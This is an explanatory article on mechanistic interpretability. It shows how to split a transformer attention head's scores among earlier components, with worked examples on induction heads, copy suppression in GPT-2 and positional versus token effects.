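# How to find which inputs drive an attention head in a transformer

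## What does an attention head read, and what could it mean for an input to drive it?

An attention head is one of the repeated units of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. It moves information from one place in a text to another. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still test methods on, has 144 heads, and larger models have many more. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how such networks compute their answers, has found heads with recognisable patterns. Some attend mostly to the previous word, and others to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. Explaining these patterns is harder than spotting them, and Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) write in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that the field still lacks tools for understanding why a model attends to a particular token.

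The input of every attention head is a sum, with a term for each earlier part of the model, so it makes sense to ask which terms matter.

### The residual stream

A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It then looks up a vector for each token, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers called the token embedding. Many models, GPT-2 among them, add a positional embedding, a second vector that depends only on the token's place in the text. (Others bring position in later, inside the heads.)

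The layers come next. A standard layer has a set of attention heads that work in parallel, followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which transforms the vector at each position independently. The heads and the MLP layer each add their output to the vector they receive, and the running total at each position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which gave the field much of its vocabulary, describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and through which every layer communicates.

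Write $x_i$ for the stream at position $i$ just before some layer. Leaving constant bias terms aside,

$$x_i = e_i + p_i + \sum_{\text{earlier heads}} h_i + \sum_{\text{earlier MLPs}} m_i ,$$

where $e_i$ is the token embedding, $p_i$ the positional embedding, and $h_i$ and $m_i$ are the outputs of each earlier head and MLP layer at that position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, reach the same kind of sum by unrolling the layer-by-layer update. Anything that supplies a term is a component. A head in the last of GPT-2 small's twelve layers reads 145 of them: two embeddings, 132 earlier heads and 11 MLP layers.

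The residual stream is a list of numbers with no labels to show which component wrote what. Researchers can identify each component's contribution by saving its output while the model runs. These contributions can cancel each other. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons erase earlier information by writing its negative. If so, two large contributions may add up to almost nothing.

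Layer normalisation slightly complicates this sum. Before a head reads the stream, the model subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation and applies learned weights. Every step except the division is a fixed operation that one can fold into the head's own matrices. The divisor is a single number per position that depends on the whole vector. In a completed run, the divisor is known and scales every term equally, so the head's input is still a sum of terms. But if one removes a term and reruns the model, the divisor changes too.

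### One head, step by step

A head has four weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. The first three project the residual stream down to a much smaller space (from 768 numbers to 64 in GPT-2 small), and $W_O$ projects back up. The position that attends is the query position, $i$, and any position it may attend to is a source position, $j$. In a model that predicts the next token, the source positions are $i$ itself and all positions before it.

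The head computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ at the query position and a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ at every source position. The dot product of the two, divided by the square root of the head's dimension, is the attention score:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} = \frac{x_i^\top \, W_Q^\top W_K \, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} .$$

Softmax then turns the scores for one query position into positive weights that sum to 1, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

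$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{j'} e^{s_{ij'}}} .$$

These weights are the attention pattern. Suppose a head has three source positions with scores 3, 1 and 0, which give weights of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. If the middle score rises from 1 to 3 and the others stay the same, the weights become 0.488, 0.488 and 0.024. The first position loses almost half its attention although its own score has not changed. Each score comes from a single pair of positions, but the softmax normalizes across all source positions, so every weight depends on all the scores.

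What the head moves is a separate matter. At each source position it computes a value $v_j = W_V x_j$. It averages the values using the attention weights and projects the result back into the stream:

$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij} \, W_O W_V \, x_j .$$

That output becomes one more term in the sum that later components read.

In both formulas the matrices occur only in pairs, so Elhage and colleagues multiply each pair together and describe a head by the two resulting matrices. The QK matrix, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, takes two stream vectors and returns a score (up to the square-root scaling). The OV matrix, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, takes the stream vector at an attended position and returns what the head would write if all its attention went there. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses row vectors instead of columns, which changes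 only where the transposes appear.

A head reads the stream in three ways: on the query side at the position that attends, and on the key and value sides at each source position. The same component can matter on one side and be irrelevant on another. Elhage and colleagues describe a thought experiment that separates choosing where to attend, which depends on the query and key sides, from moving content, which depends on the value side. You run the model once and save every attention pattern, then run it again with those patterns frozen. The second run only moves content, so in a model made only of attention layers, and with layer normalisation set aside, its output is a linear function of the input tokens.

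### Completing "Aunt Sally"

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The model continues with "Sally". Induction heads make this kind of completion possible. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) define an induction head by how it behaves on a repeated sequence of random tokens. It attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one (prefix matching), and its output makes the model more likely to predict that token (copying).

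A head can't do prefix matching with token embeddings alone. At the second "Aunt", the head's query can carry the information that the current token is "Aunt". But the head has to attend to "Sally", and the token embedding of "Sally" doesn't show that "Aunt" came before it. The head could match the second "Aunt" with the first, but then it would attend one position too early.

An earlier head fills the gap. In the simplest version of the mechanism, which Elhage and colleagues worked out in attention-only models of two layers, it goes like this:

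1. At "Sally", a previous-token head in the first layer attends one position back and adds to the stream a vector that encodes "the token before this one was Aunt".
2. At the second "Aunt", the induction head forms its query from the token embedding of "Aunt".
3. At "Sally", the induction head forms its key largely from what the previous-token head wrote there. Query and key match, and the score is high.
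4. On the value side the induction head reads the token embedding of "Sally", and its OV matrix turns this into a push towards "Sally" as the next token.

When an earlier head's output feeds a later head's keys in this way, Elhage and colleagues call it K-composition. Q-composition and V-composition are the counterparts for queries and values. An induction head can also work by Q-composition, as the walkthrough *Induction heads—illustrated* explains. In that case, the earlier head copies the position of the first "Aunt" to the second, and the induction head's query then picks out the position after the first "Aunt". This mechanism appears to form less easily, and it needs positional information in the residual stream, which some architectures keep out.

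Real models are messier. Kamath and colleagues traced the heads that bring "Aunt" information onto the "Sally" token in Haiku, and found that a match between first names on the query side and titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." on the key side explained most of their scores. These heads therefore do more than attend one token back, but the analysis left out positional information, so it can't show how much position matters. The heads that then attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" seem to combine two heuristics, one for any name and one for names of aunts and uncles. The previous-token head is also an idealisation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) identifies a head in a trained language model that on average puts most of its attention one position back, but other heads in the model perform some of the same function. Deleting a single piece of the query weights eliminated attention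 to recent tokens in all the heads that had a fair amount of it.

The evidence is also weaker for larger models. Olsson and colleagues describe their evidence that induction heads underlie in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but they had mainly correlations for large models.

### Three meanings of "drive"

In the four-step version, at least three inputs could reasonably be called the induction head's driver, depending on the question being asked: the embedding of "Aunt" at the query position, the previous-token head's output at "Sally", and the embedding of "Sally" itself.

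- What makes the head attend where it does? The answer lies on the query and key sides, with "Aunt" and the previous-token head.
- What does the head carry from there? The answer lies on the value side, with "Sally".
- What would change if an input were missing? No amount of inspecting the original run settles this, because it concerns a different run.

People do confuse these. Kamath and colleagues point to their own group's earlier work, which drew a graph of influences for the "Aunt Sally" prompt. The graph showed a strong link from "Sally" in the text to "Sally" in the output, and it was correct about what the heads carried. But because the method froze the attention patterns, the graph showed only that the model produced "Sally" because it attended to "Sally", which they concede is not a useful explanation.

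The question about missing inputs rests on the difference between a component's contribution and its causal effect. A component's contribution is the share of a score or an output that it supplies in the computation the model actually performed. We can calculate contributions by saving the terms and applying the head's matrices to each, and the results add up to the whole score or output. A component's causal effect is how much some result changes when we remove or replace the component's output, so measuring it takes an intervention such as ablation or path patching.

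The same contribution to an attention score can affect the attention weight very differently, depending on the scores at other positions. Suppose the induction head's score at "Sally" is 6, with 4 of those points (two thirds) from the previous-token head, and there is one rival position. If the rival's score is 1, removing those 4 points lowers the weight on "Sally" from 0.993 to 0.731, so the head still attends mainly to "Sally". If the rival's score is 3, removing them lowers the weight from 0.953 to 0.269, so the head now attends mostly to the rival.

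Barez and colleagues build the same distinction into their proposed standards for the field. They write $a(S,x)$ for the importance that a method assigns to components $S$ on input $x$, and

$$s(S,x) = M(\text{model on } x) - M(\text{model on } x \text{ with } S \text{ replaced})$$

for the measured effect, where $M$ is a number that tracks the behaviour of interest. They then ask how well the two correlate across many inputs. The definition also makes plain that a causal effect is never a property of the component alone. It depends on what one puts in the component's place and on what one measures afterwards.

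The choice of outcome matters because much of the causal evidence about heads concerns how a head affects the model, not how inputs affect the head. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment that set the output of every induction head to zero. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance at predicting synthetic sequences, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before but still better than chance. Zeroing an equal number of other heads had little effect. This is good evidence that induction heads are needed for the task, but it doesn't show which inputs drive those heads.

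An intervention on the input side changes what a head reads. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, split the weights of GPT-2 small into simple pieces and found that two pieces in an induction head belong together, a query piece active on names and a key piece active on tokens that follow names. Deleting the pair suppressed the head's induction pattern. Kamath and colleagues instead intervened on the stream, turning down the "name of an aunt or uncle" signal at "Sally" only where it entered the attention scores of selected heads. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and gave generic aunt names. This required changing between 3 and 10 per cent of the heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, fewer than half as many were enough. They suspect that later heads otherwise compensate when earlier ones stop attending.

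### What a plot of the attention pattern leaves out

A head's activity is usually shown as a grid of its attention weights, with query positions down one side and source positions along the other. This plot is often useful. Elhage and colleagues note that, for a fair number of tokens, a model's behaviour can be explained by observing that an induction head attended to an earlier token and predicted that it would recur. However, the plot does not adequately answer any of the three questions about what drives the head.

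A plot of a head's attention weights can't explain why the head attends where it does. Each weight comes from summing terms into a score and then normalizing that score against those of other positions with a softmax, and the plot shows neither step. On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the induction head's plot would have a bright cell linking the second "Aunt" to "Sally", but it wouldn't show the previous-token head, which the textbook mechanism needs. The previous-token head's own plot shows that it attends one position back, but not that anything later depends on it.

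A head can also give a token a large weight but move little information from it, because the head writes the weight multiplied by a transformed value vector, and that vector may be tiny. For example, when an induction head finds no earlier copy of the current token, it attends to the first token in the text and does nothing. This pattern, known as an attention sink, is common in other heads too. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) describes randomly chosen heads that focus on the first token and often have no effect there. Ferrando and colleagues discuss the usual fix, which is to scale each weight by the size of the vector it multiplies. The scaled weights give a better idea of how much information the head moved, but they don't show what that information was or which component wrote it.

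As for missing inputs, the grid doesn't show how far the top position's score is above the others. With only two positions, a lead of 5 points gives the higher-scoring one a weight of 0.993 and a lead of 10 gives it 0.99995, which look identical on a colour scale. If a component that contributed 6 points to that position's score is removed, its weight falls to 0.27 in the first case but only to 0.98 in the second.

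## How can an attention score be split among the components behind it?

An attention score depends on two residual streams, one at the query position and one at the source position, and each stream is a sum of the outputs of all earlier components. With any layer-norm scaling held fixed, the score is linear in each stream, so we can divide it exactly among those components.

If we ignore normalisation and bias terms for now, the score is $x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j$ divided by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$. This expression is bilinear, which means that it is linear in either the query position's vector $x_i$ or the source vector $x_j$ when the other is fixed. If both vectors are sums, the score therefore expands into one term for each pair of summands, just as $(a+b)(c+d)$ equals $ac+ad+bc+bd$.

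### A table of component pairs

Write $c_{a,i}$ for what component $a$ added to the stream at position $i$. Then $x_i=\sum_a c_{a,i}$ and $x_j=\sum_b c_{b,j}$, and the score becomes

$$s_{ij}=\sum_a\sum_b \frac{c_{a,i}^\top\, W_{QK}\, c_{b,j}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} .$$

Each term belongs to one pair of components, $a$ on the query side and $b$ on the key side. A head in the last layer of GPT-2 small takes input from 145 components on each side, so its score for one pair of positions is a sum of 21,025 terms. Researchers can make the split coarser by adding terms together, for instance grouping those that come from tokens and those that come from positions. They can also make it finer by using pairs of learned features, as *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) does for a model trained on the board game Othello. Unlike the exact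 sum over components, that expansion is approximate, because the features don't reproduce the residual stream perfectly.

The table for one pair of positions in the "Aunt Sally" prompt might look like this, with invented numbers and only four components on each side. The query position is the second "Aunt" and the source position is "Sally".

| Query side (rows), key side (columns) | Token embedding | Position | Previous-token head | First MLP | Row total |
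|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 0.5 | 0.0 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 5.0 |
| Position | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Previous-token head | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| First MLP | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Column total | 0.8 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 8.2 |

The largest cell, 3.4, pairs the token embedding of "Aunt" at the query position with what the previous-token head wrote at "Sally". The textbook induction head depends on this match.

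The size of a cell depends on the QK matrix as well as on the two vectors. Lee and colleagues note that the rank of this matrix is at most the head's dimension. In GPT-2 small, the rank is at most 64 and the vectors have 768 dimensions, so on both the query and key sides at least 704 independent directions can't affect the score. A component could write a long vector into those directions and contribute nothing to the score, so the length of a component's output is a poor guide to its importance for a particular head.

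### One side at a time

Often 21,025 terms are more than anyone wants. Adding up each column of the table gives the key-side split: 0.8 from the token embedding at "Sally", 0.4 from position, 4.0 from the previous-token head and 3.0 from the first MLP. Adding up each row gives the query-side split, 5.0, 0.9, 0.1 and 2.2. There is no need to fill in the table first. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, write the two splits directly, keeping one side whole and breaking up the other. In the notation used here,

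$$s_{ij}=\sum_b \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\,c_{b,j}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}=\sum_a \frac{c_{a,i}^\top W_{QK}\,x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} .$$

The shorter list doesn't show which component each entry was matched with. For example, most of the previous-token head's key-side figure of 4.0 comes from a match with the embedding of "Aunt", but the list shows only the total.

Each list adds up to the full score of 8.2, so adding a figure from one list to a figure from the other can count part of the score twice. The embedding of "Aunt" contributes 5.0 points and the previous-token head 4.0. These sum to 9.0, more than the whole score, because both figures include the 3.4 in their shared cell. Together the two account for 5.0 + 4.0 − 3.4 = 5.6 points, and removing both from the sums would lower the score to 2.6. The same applies to a component that appears on both sides. The first MLP supplies 2.2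 points through the query and 3.0 through the key, but the cells that involve it on at least one side add up to 3.9, not 5.2.

There is no correct way to divide the shared cell between the query and the key either. Its value, 3.4, is the product of a factor from each, and it would be zero if either factor were zero. Dividing it would be like dividing a field's area into a part due to its length and a part due to its width.

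### Why a constant contribution has no effect

So far the split covers a single source position, but the attention pattern depends on the scores at all of them, and this changes which contributions matter. The example below keeps the query at the second "Aunt" and uses only three source positions from the prompt, the first "Aunt", "Sally" and "was". The "Sally" column repeats the key-side split from the table above, and the other figures are also invented.

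| Key-side component | "Aunt" | "Sally" | "was" | Standard deviation | "Sally" minus "was" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.16 | −0.4 |
| Position | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.16 | −0.2 |
| Previous-token head | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.89 | 4.0 |
| First MLP | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 4.2 | 8.2 | 4.8 | 1.76 | 3.4 |
| Attention weight | 1.7% | 95.1% | 3.2% | | |

The first MLP makes the largest contribution to the three scores, supplying 9 of their 17.2 total points, against 4 for the previous-token head. Removing the MLP's contribution lowers the scores to 1.2, 5.2 and 1.8 but leaves the attention weights unchanged, with 95.1% on "Sally". Removing only the previous-token head's contribution changes the scores to 4.2, 4.2 and 4.8. The weight on "Sally" then falls to 26%, and "was" has the largest weight, at 48%.

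The reason is a one-line property of softmax. Add the same number $m$ to every score and it cancels:

$$\frac{e^{s_{ij}+m}}{\sum_{j'}e^{s_{ij'}+m}}=\frac{e^{m}\,e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{m}\sum_{j'}e^{s_{ij'}}}=A_{ij}.$$

A component that raises all source positions equally has therefore done nothing to the pattern, however large the number.

Statements like "component X supplies half of the score" don't mean much, because the zero point of the scores is arbitrary. In the example, the previous-token head supplies 4 of the 8.2 points at "Sally", or 49%. If another component added 10 points at every position, that share would drop to 22%, even though the attention pattern and the previous-token head's contribution would be unchanged.

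A finding of "no effect" applies only to the side and query tested. The first MLP could contribute a constant on the key side and still matter a great deal on the query side, which depends on whether its row there varies from source to source. And a component that contributes equally at these three positions may contribute unequally in another text.

### Spread and differences

What counts, then, is how unevenly a component contributes across the source positions. One measure of this is the standard deviation of its contributions,

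$$\operatorname{std}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\,c_{b,j}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right),$$

which Chen and colleagues use in UNPACK, their procedure for tracing a prediction back through a model. In the example it is 1.89 for the previous-token head, 0.16 for the token embedding, 0.16 for position and zero for the MLP. That ranking agrees with what happened to the weights.

A standard deviation has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a component pulls attention towards "Sally" or away from it. The components' standard deviations also don't add up to that of the full scores. The previous-token head's standard deviation is 1.89, larger than the full scores' 1.76, because the embedding and position terms slightly offset the head's contribution.

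A more serious problem is that differences among very low scores increase the spread but barely change the attention pattern, because softmax maps all of those scores to nearly zero. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* points out that much of the variance in attention scores comes from such differences. Suppose a fifth component lowers the score of "was" by 6 points and leaves the other two scores unchanged. Its standard deviation is 2.83, the largest of all the components, yet removing it only reduces the attention on "Sally" from 98% to 95%. Removing the previous-token head instead reduces it from 98% to 50%. That head has a smaller spread but matters far more, because it separates the highest score from the others, while the fifth component only lowers a score that was already low.

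Comparing two source positions avoids these problems, at the cost of having to choose the two. The difference between two scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their attention weights:

$$s_{ij}-s_{ij'}=\ln\frac{A_{ij}}{A_{ij'}} .$$

The attention score for "Sally" is 3.4 points higher than the score for "was", which gives a ratio of 30 to 1 in attention. The difference is exactly the sum of 4.0 from the previous-token head, −0.4 from the token embedding, −0.2 from position and zero from the MLP. Removing the previous-token head's 4 points multiplies the ratio by $e^{-4}$ and leaves about 0.55 to 1. Subtracting the scores cancels anything that contributes equally to both positions. The difference doesn't cover a third position, so a single comparison can mislead if several competing positions have close scores.

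There is also a local measure, which takes the current weights into account. Let $r_j$ be a component's contribution at source position $j$, and scale all its contributions up by a small fraction $\varepsilon$. The derivative of softmax gives the change in each weight:

$$\Delta A_{ij}\approx \varepsilon\,A_{ij}\Big(r_j-\sum_{j'}A_{ij'}\,r_{j'}\Big).$$

The bracket subtracts the contribution's attention-weighted average from the contribution, so a constant contribution again gives zero, and positions with almost no weight barely affect the result. But the formula is accurate only for small changes. For the previous-token head at "Sally", it gives 0.951 × (4 − 3.80), or about 0.19. Extrapolating to complete removal predicts a loss of 19 percentage points, but the real loss is 69. When one position already has nearly all the attention, small changes to the scores have little effect, so a gradient-based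 method will underestimate the component that put the attention there.

### Holding the normalisation scale fixed

The account so far leaves out layer normalisation. Only its division step is hard to split among components, because the divisor at position $j$, written $\sigma_j$, depends on the whole residual stream vector there rather than on any single component.

The usual solution is to record the divisor during the run and use that value for every component. With $\bar c$ for a component's output after subtracting its mean, and the learned weights folded into $W_{QK}$, the score is

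$$s_{ij}=\sum_a\sum_b\frac{\bar c_{a,i}^{\,\top}\,W_{QK}\,\bar c_{b,j}}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j\,\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} .$$

In TransformerLens, a software library for this kind of analysis, one function centres each component and divides all of them by the stored scale (*Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py*, 2026). According to a comment in the code, this is because the scale is global across the residual stream for each layer and position. Normalising each component by its own standard deviation would give all of them the same length, and they would no longer add up to the head's input.

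Biases, the constant vectors that a model's layers add regardless of the input, need a place in the table too. Some of them sit in the residual stream, because attention and MLP layers add constants along with their outputs. TransformerLens collects these into a separate row labelled "bias". (If one keeps MLP layers whole, their biases stay in the MLP rows.) The head also has biases of its own, $b_Q$ in the query and $b_K$ in the key. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, expand the product:

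$$(W_Qx_i+b_Q)^\top(W_Kx_j+b_K)=x_i^\top W_{QK}x_j+b_Q^\top W_Kx_j+x_i^\top W_Q^\top b_K+b_Q^\top b_K .$$

The last two terms don't depend on the source position, so they cancel in the softmax, and the key bias never affects where a head attends. The term with the query bias remains, and it raises the scores of some source positions relative to others whatever the query contains. One can treat it as an extra query-side row. *On attention heads and bilinear forms* (2026) contains a general proof that appending one constant coordinate to every stream vector lets a single bilinear form cover the linear and constant terms as well.

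### Interference through the shared scale

The split is exact for that run when the divisors are held at their recorded values, but the components still affect one another through the divisors, and the table doesn't show this. In the example, another component could write a long vector at "Sally" in a direction that the QK matrix ignores. Its contribution to the score would be zero. But if it raised the divisor at "Sally" by 20%, every other contribution there would shrink, the score would fall from 8.2 to 6.8, and the attention on "Sally" would drop from 95% to 83%.

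The division also changes the conclusion about the first MLP. Its contributions are no longer constant but 3, 2.5 and 3, and removing them while holding the divisors fixed would raise the weight on "Sally" to 89%. A component that writes the same vector at every position contributes equally only if the positions have the same divisor, so the test for constancy has to come after the division.

A larger divisor at the query position is less of a problem. It shrinks all the scores by the same factor, which flattens the attention pattern but can't change which position gets the most attention. For example, a 20% larger divisor lowers the attention on "Sally" from 95% to 91%.

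Menary and colleagues studied this kind of interference in general, asking when a head could attend based on one sort of information, such as position, without disturbance from the rest of the stream. They prove that, with normalisation at the head's input, this requires each sort of information to have a vector of constant length, at right angles to all the others. A model would have to learn that arrangement in training. If it doesn't, the leftover variation acts like noise on the lengths of the queries and keys.

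For a head that puts nearly all its attention on one token, they predict that small noise has no effect, but that beyond some threshold the attention jumps to another token, which they call circuit collapse. In the example, the divisor at "Sally" would have to grow by 71%, lowering its score from 8.2 to 4.8, before "was" overtook it. A contribution that softmax ignores can still make the head more sensitive to changes of scale. Without the MLP's constant 3 points, the scores would be 5.2 and 1.8, and the divisor would have to grow by 189%.

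Their experiments used small transformers trained to add numbers:

- They measured how much the lengths of the stream vectors varied, weighting each vector by the attention it received. In the main model, 90% of the lengths lay within 20% of the median.
- They added random noise to the lengths of queries and keys, one layer at a time. One per cent of the sharply focused attention distributions collapsed at a noise level of 11%. In two variants of the model, noise of 7.5% and 5.5% was enough for the same rate of collapse.
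- They added noise to all layers at once, this time to the lengths of the attended messages as well. Accuracy per token fell by about 10% at a noise level of just 1%. Noise on queries and keys alone did most of its damage, at low levels, through heads with spread-out attention, and sharply focused heads held up well.

These numbers put an upper limit on how bad the interference could be in one small model on one task. They don't show that interference occurs, because Menary and colleagues simulated the noise and haven't observed interference directly. A fully trained model may have learned to manage it on familiar inputs.

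*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) gives more direct evidence of the error from holding the scale fixed, though for GPT-2 small's output scores (its logits) and not its attention scores. For every attention head, it compares the head's contribution to the score of the correct next token, calculated by treating the last normalisation as linear, with the direct effect of removing the head's output. Over 1,000 sequences, the calculated contribution differed from the direct effect by 49% on average. In a version of the model fine-tuned to work without normalisation, the gap was zero. The percentage may not carry over to attention scores, but the error has the same source, which is that removing a component changes the scale.

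### Why head L10H7 attends to one name and not another

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, applied the two-sided split to L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small). When earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text, L10H7 attends back to that token and lowers its score as the next word. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers favour "love", and the head lowers the score of "love", which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression and estimate that it accounts for 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's output across a large sample of web text.

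The researchers split the attention score on the indirect object identification (IOI) task, in which a text mentions two people and repeats one of the names, and the model must predict the other. After "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", the right next word is "Alice". Name mover heads copy "Alice" to the final position as the predicted next word. Head L10H7 then attends to "Alice" more than to the first "Bob" and lowers the model's score for "Alice" as the next word, though not by enough to change the model's answer.

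To find out why the head prefers "Alice", they split the difference between the two scores. Leaving out the square-root factor, and with $q$ for the stream vector at the final position and $k$ for the vectors at the two names, the difference is

$$\Delta s=q^\top W_{QK}\,\big(k^{\text{Alice}}-k^{\text{Bob}}\big).$$

The difference between the scores for two names is still bilinear, with a difference of two vectors on the key side, so the same table of pairs applies. The subtraction cancels whatever the two names have in common, as well as the head's key bias. McDougall and colleagues found that the query and key biases had little effect on the result.

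L10H7 attends more to "Alice" mainly because of what two name mover heads, L9H6 and L9H9, wrote at the end of the sentence (the query side) and what the first MLP layer wrote at the names (the key side). The first MLP matters here, unlike in the earlier example, because its output differs from name to name. In GPT-2 small, this layer's output largely replaces the token embedding as the record of which token is at each position. When McDougall and colleagues subtracted the original token embedding from the residual stream just after this layer, the model's average prediction error over 3,000 documents fell very slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

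An intervention supports the query-side result. Replacing what the name movers send to L10H7 with its value on prompts where no name repeats almost eliminated the head's preference for "Alice", leaving an average attention gap of 0.08 between the two names.

They then split the contributions further to test whether L10H7 responds to predictions. If it does, the relevant part of a name mover's output should lie along the unembedding vector of "Alice", which the model's final step compares with the stream to score "Alice" as the next word. So they divided each query-side term into parts parallel and perpendicular to that vector, and each key-side term into parts parallel and perpendicular to the first MLP's output, which turned each cell of the table into four.

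For both name movers, the part perpendicular to the unembedding vector was slightly more important than the parallel part. The simple explanation accounts for somewhat less than half of what these two heads contribute.

The head's weights show that it can recognise a predicted token from the unembedding direction, but in actual runs it also uses something else. McDougall and colleagues fed the QK matrix the unembedding vector of each token in the vocabulary on the query side and the first MLP's output for every token on the key side. For 95.72% of tokens, the best match was the token itself. But when they recomputed the head's attention on ordinary text from the unembedding directions alone, they recovered only 25% of its effect on the output. Adding the directions of closely related tokens (such as plurals and capitalised forms) and fitting a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary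 raised this to 61%. They don't know what the part perpendicular to the unembedding direction represents, only that it comes from the same name mover heads.

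## How much of a head's attention comes from position and how much from the tokens?

Head L10H7 reads the outputs of more than a hundred earlier components, while a head in GPT-2's first layer reads only the token embedding and the positional embedding. The first layer is therefore the easiest place to tell whether a head attends to a token because of its identity or its position.

A plot of a head's attention pattern can't separate the effect of position from the effect of the tokens. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), a study of translation models, called a head "positional" if its largest weight fell on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice, these heads attended to the token just before or just after the current one. The label describes where a head attends but not why. A head that attends from "Jackson" to the "Michael" before it could be responding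 to the distance or to the name.

### Four pairings of token and position

In the first layer the stream at position $i$ is $e_i + p_i$, the token embedding plus the positional embedding. The table of component pairs then has just four cells:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{e_i^\top W_{QK}\,e_j+e_i^\top W_{QK}\,p_j+p_i^\top W_{QK}\,e_j+p_i^\top W_{QK}\,p_j}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} .$$

- The token-token term makes the head attend from one token to particular others wherever they stand, such as earlier copies of the same token.
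- The token-position term has the current token on the query side and a position on the key side. It could make a full stop, say, attend to the start of the text.
- The position-token term makes the head favour certain tokens when the query is at certain positions.
- The position-position term ignores the words altogether and can produce a preference for nearby positions.

It isn't obvious how the last term could favour "one token back", since $p_i$ and $p_j$ each encode an absolute position. Elhage and colleagues explain it with positional embeddings that trace sine waves. Take one pair of dimensions, with $p_i=(\cos\omega i,\ \sin\omega i)$. Moving $k$ places along the text rotates this vector by the angle $\omega k$. If the QK matrix applies that same rotation to $p_j$, the term becomes

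$$p_i^\top W_{QK}\,p_j=\cos\big(\omega(i-j-k)\big),$$

which is largest when $j=i-k$. The wave repeats, so the head needs several frequencies to single out one offset. Elhage and colleagues found a few mainly positional heads in their one-layer models, including one that attends to either the present token or the previous one.

GPT-2's query bias adds two more terms, one for the source token and one for the source position. Neither depends on anything at the query position.

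### A positional kernel times a content factor

To compare position with content at the source, keep the query whole and sort the terms by what they contain on the key side. Let $u_j$ be the sum of all terms with the position $p_j$, and $c_j$ the sum of all terms with the token $e_j$. Softmax exponentiates the score, and the exponential of a sum is a product, $e^{u_j+c_j}=e^{u_j}e^{c_j}$. So

$$A_{ij}=\frac{K_j\,C_j}{\sum_{j'}K_{j'}\,C_{j'}},\qquad K_j=\frac{e^{u_j}}{\sum_{j'}e^{u_{j'}}},\qquad C_j=e^{c_j}.$$

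$K$ is the positional kernel, the attention pattern the head would have if every source token were the same. $C$ is the content factor, which multiplies each token's share before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1.

Suppose a head has three source positions and its kernel favours the nearest.

| | One back | Two back | Three back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional part of the score | 1.79 | 1.10 | 0 |
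| Kernel | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Token part of the score | 0 | 0 | 2.30 |
| Content factor | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Kernel × content factor | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Attention weight | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.53 |

The products sum to 1.9, and dividing each one by that total gives the attention weights. The third token gets most of the attention although the kernel gives its position only a tenth.

That 0.53 can't be divided into a percentage from position and a percentage from the token, because the two factors multiply. With identical tokens the weight would be 0.1, and with a flat kernel it would be 0.83. The effects of position and token do add in the differences between scores, and only those differences affect the pattern. Compared with the nearest position's score, the third's is 1.79 lower because of position and 2.30 higher because of its token, so it is 0.51 higher overall.

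The kernel can also depend on the current token, because $u_j$ includes the token-position term. A head has one characteristic kernel only if that dependence is weak.

### What the weights of GPT-2's first layer show

In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) used GPT-2's weights to calculate all six terms (the four pairings and the two from the query bias). They were studying detokenization, the process by which early layers reassemble words and names that the tokenizer has split. For example, "Sapiens" reaches the model as "sap" and "iens". To put it back together, a head has to attend to tokens that are both related and close.

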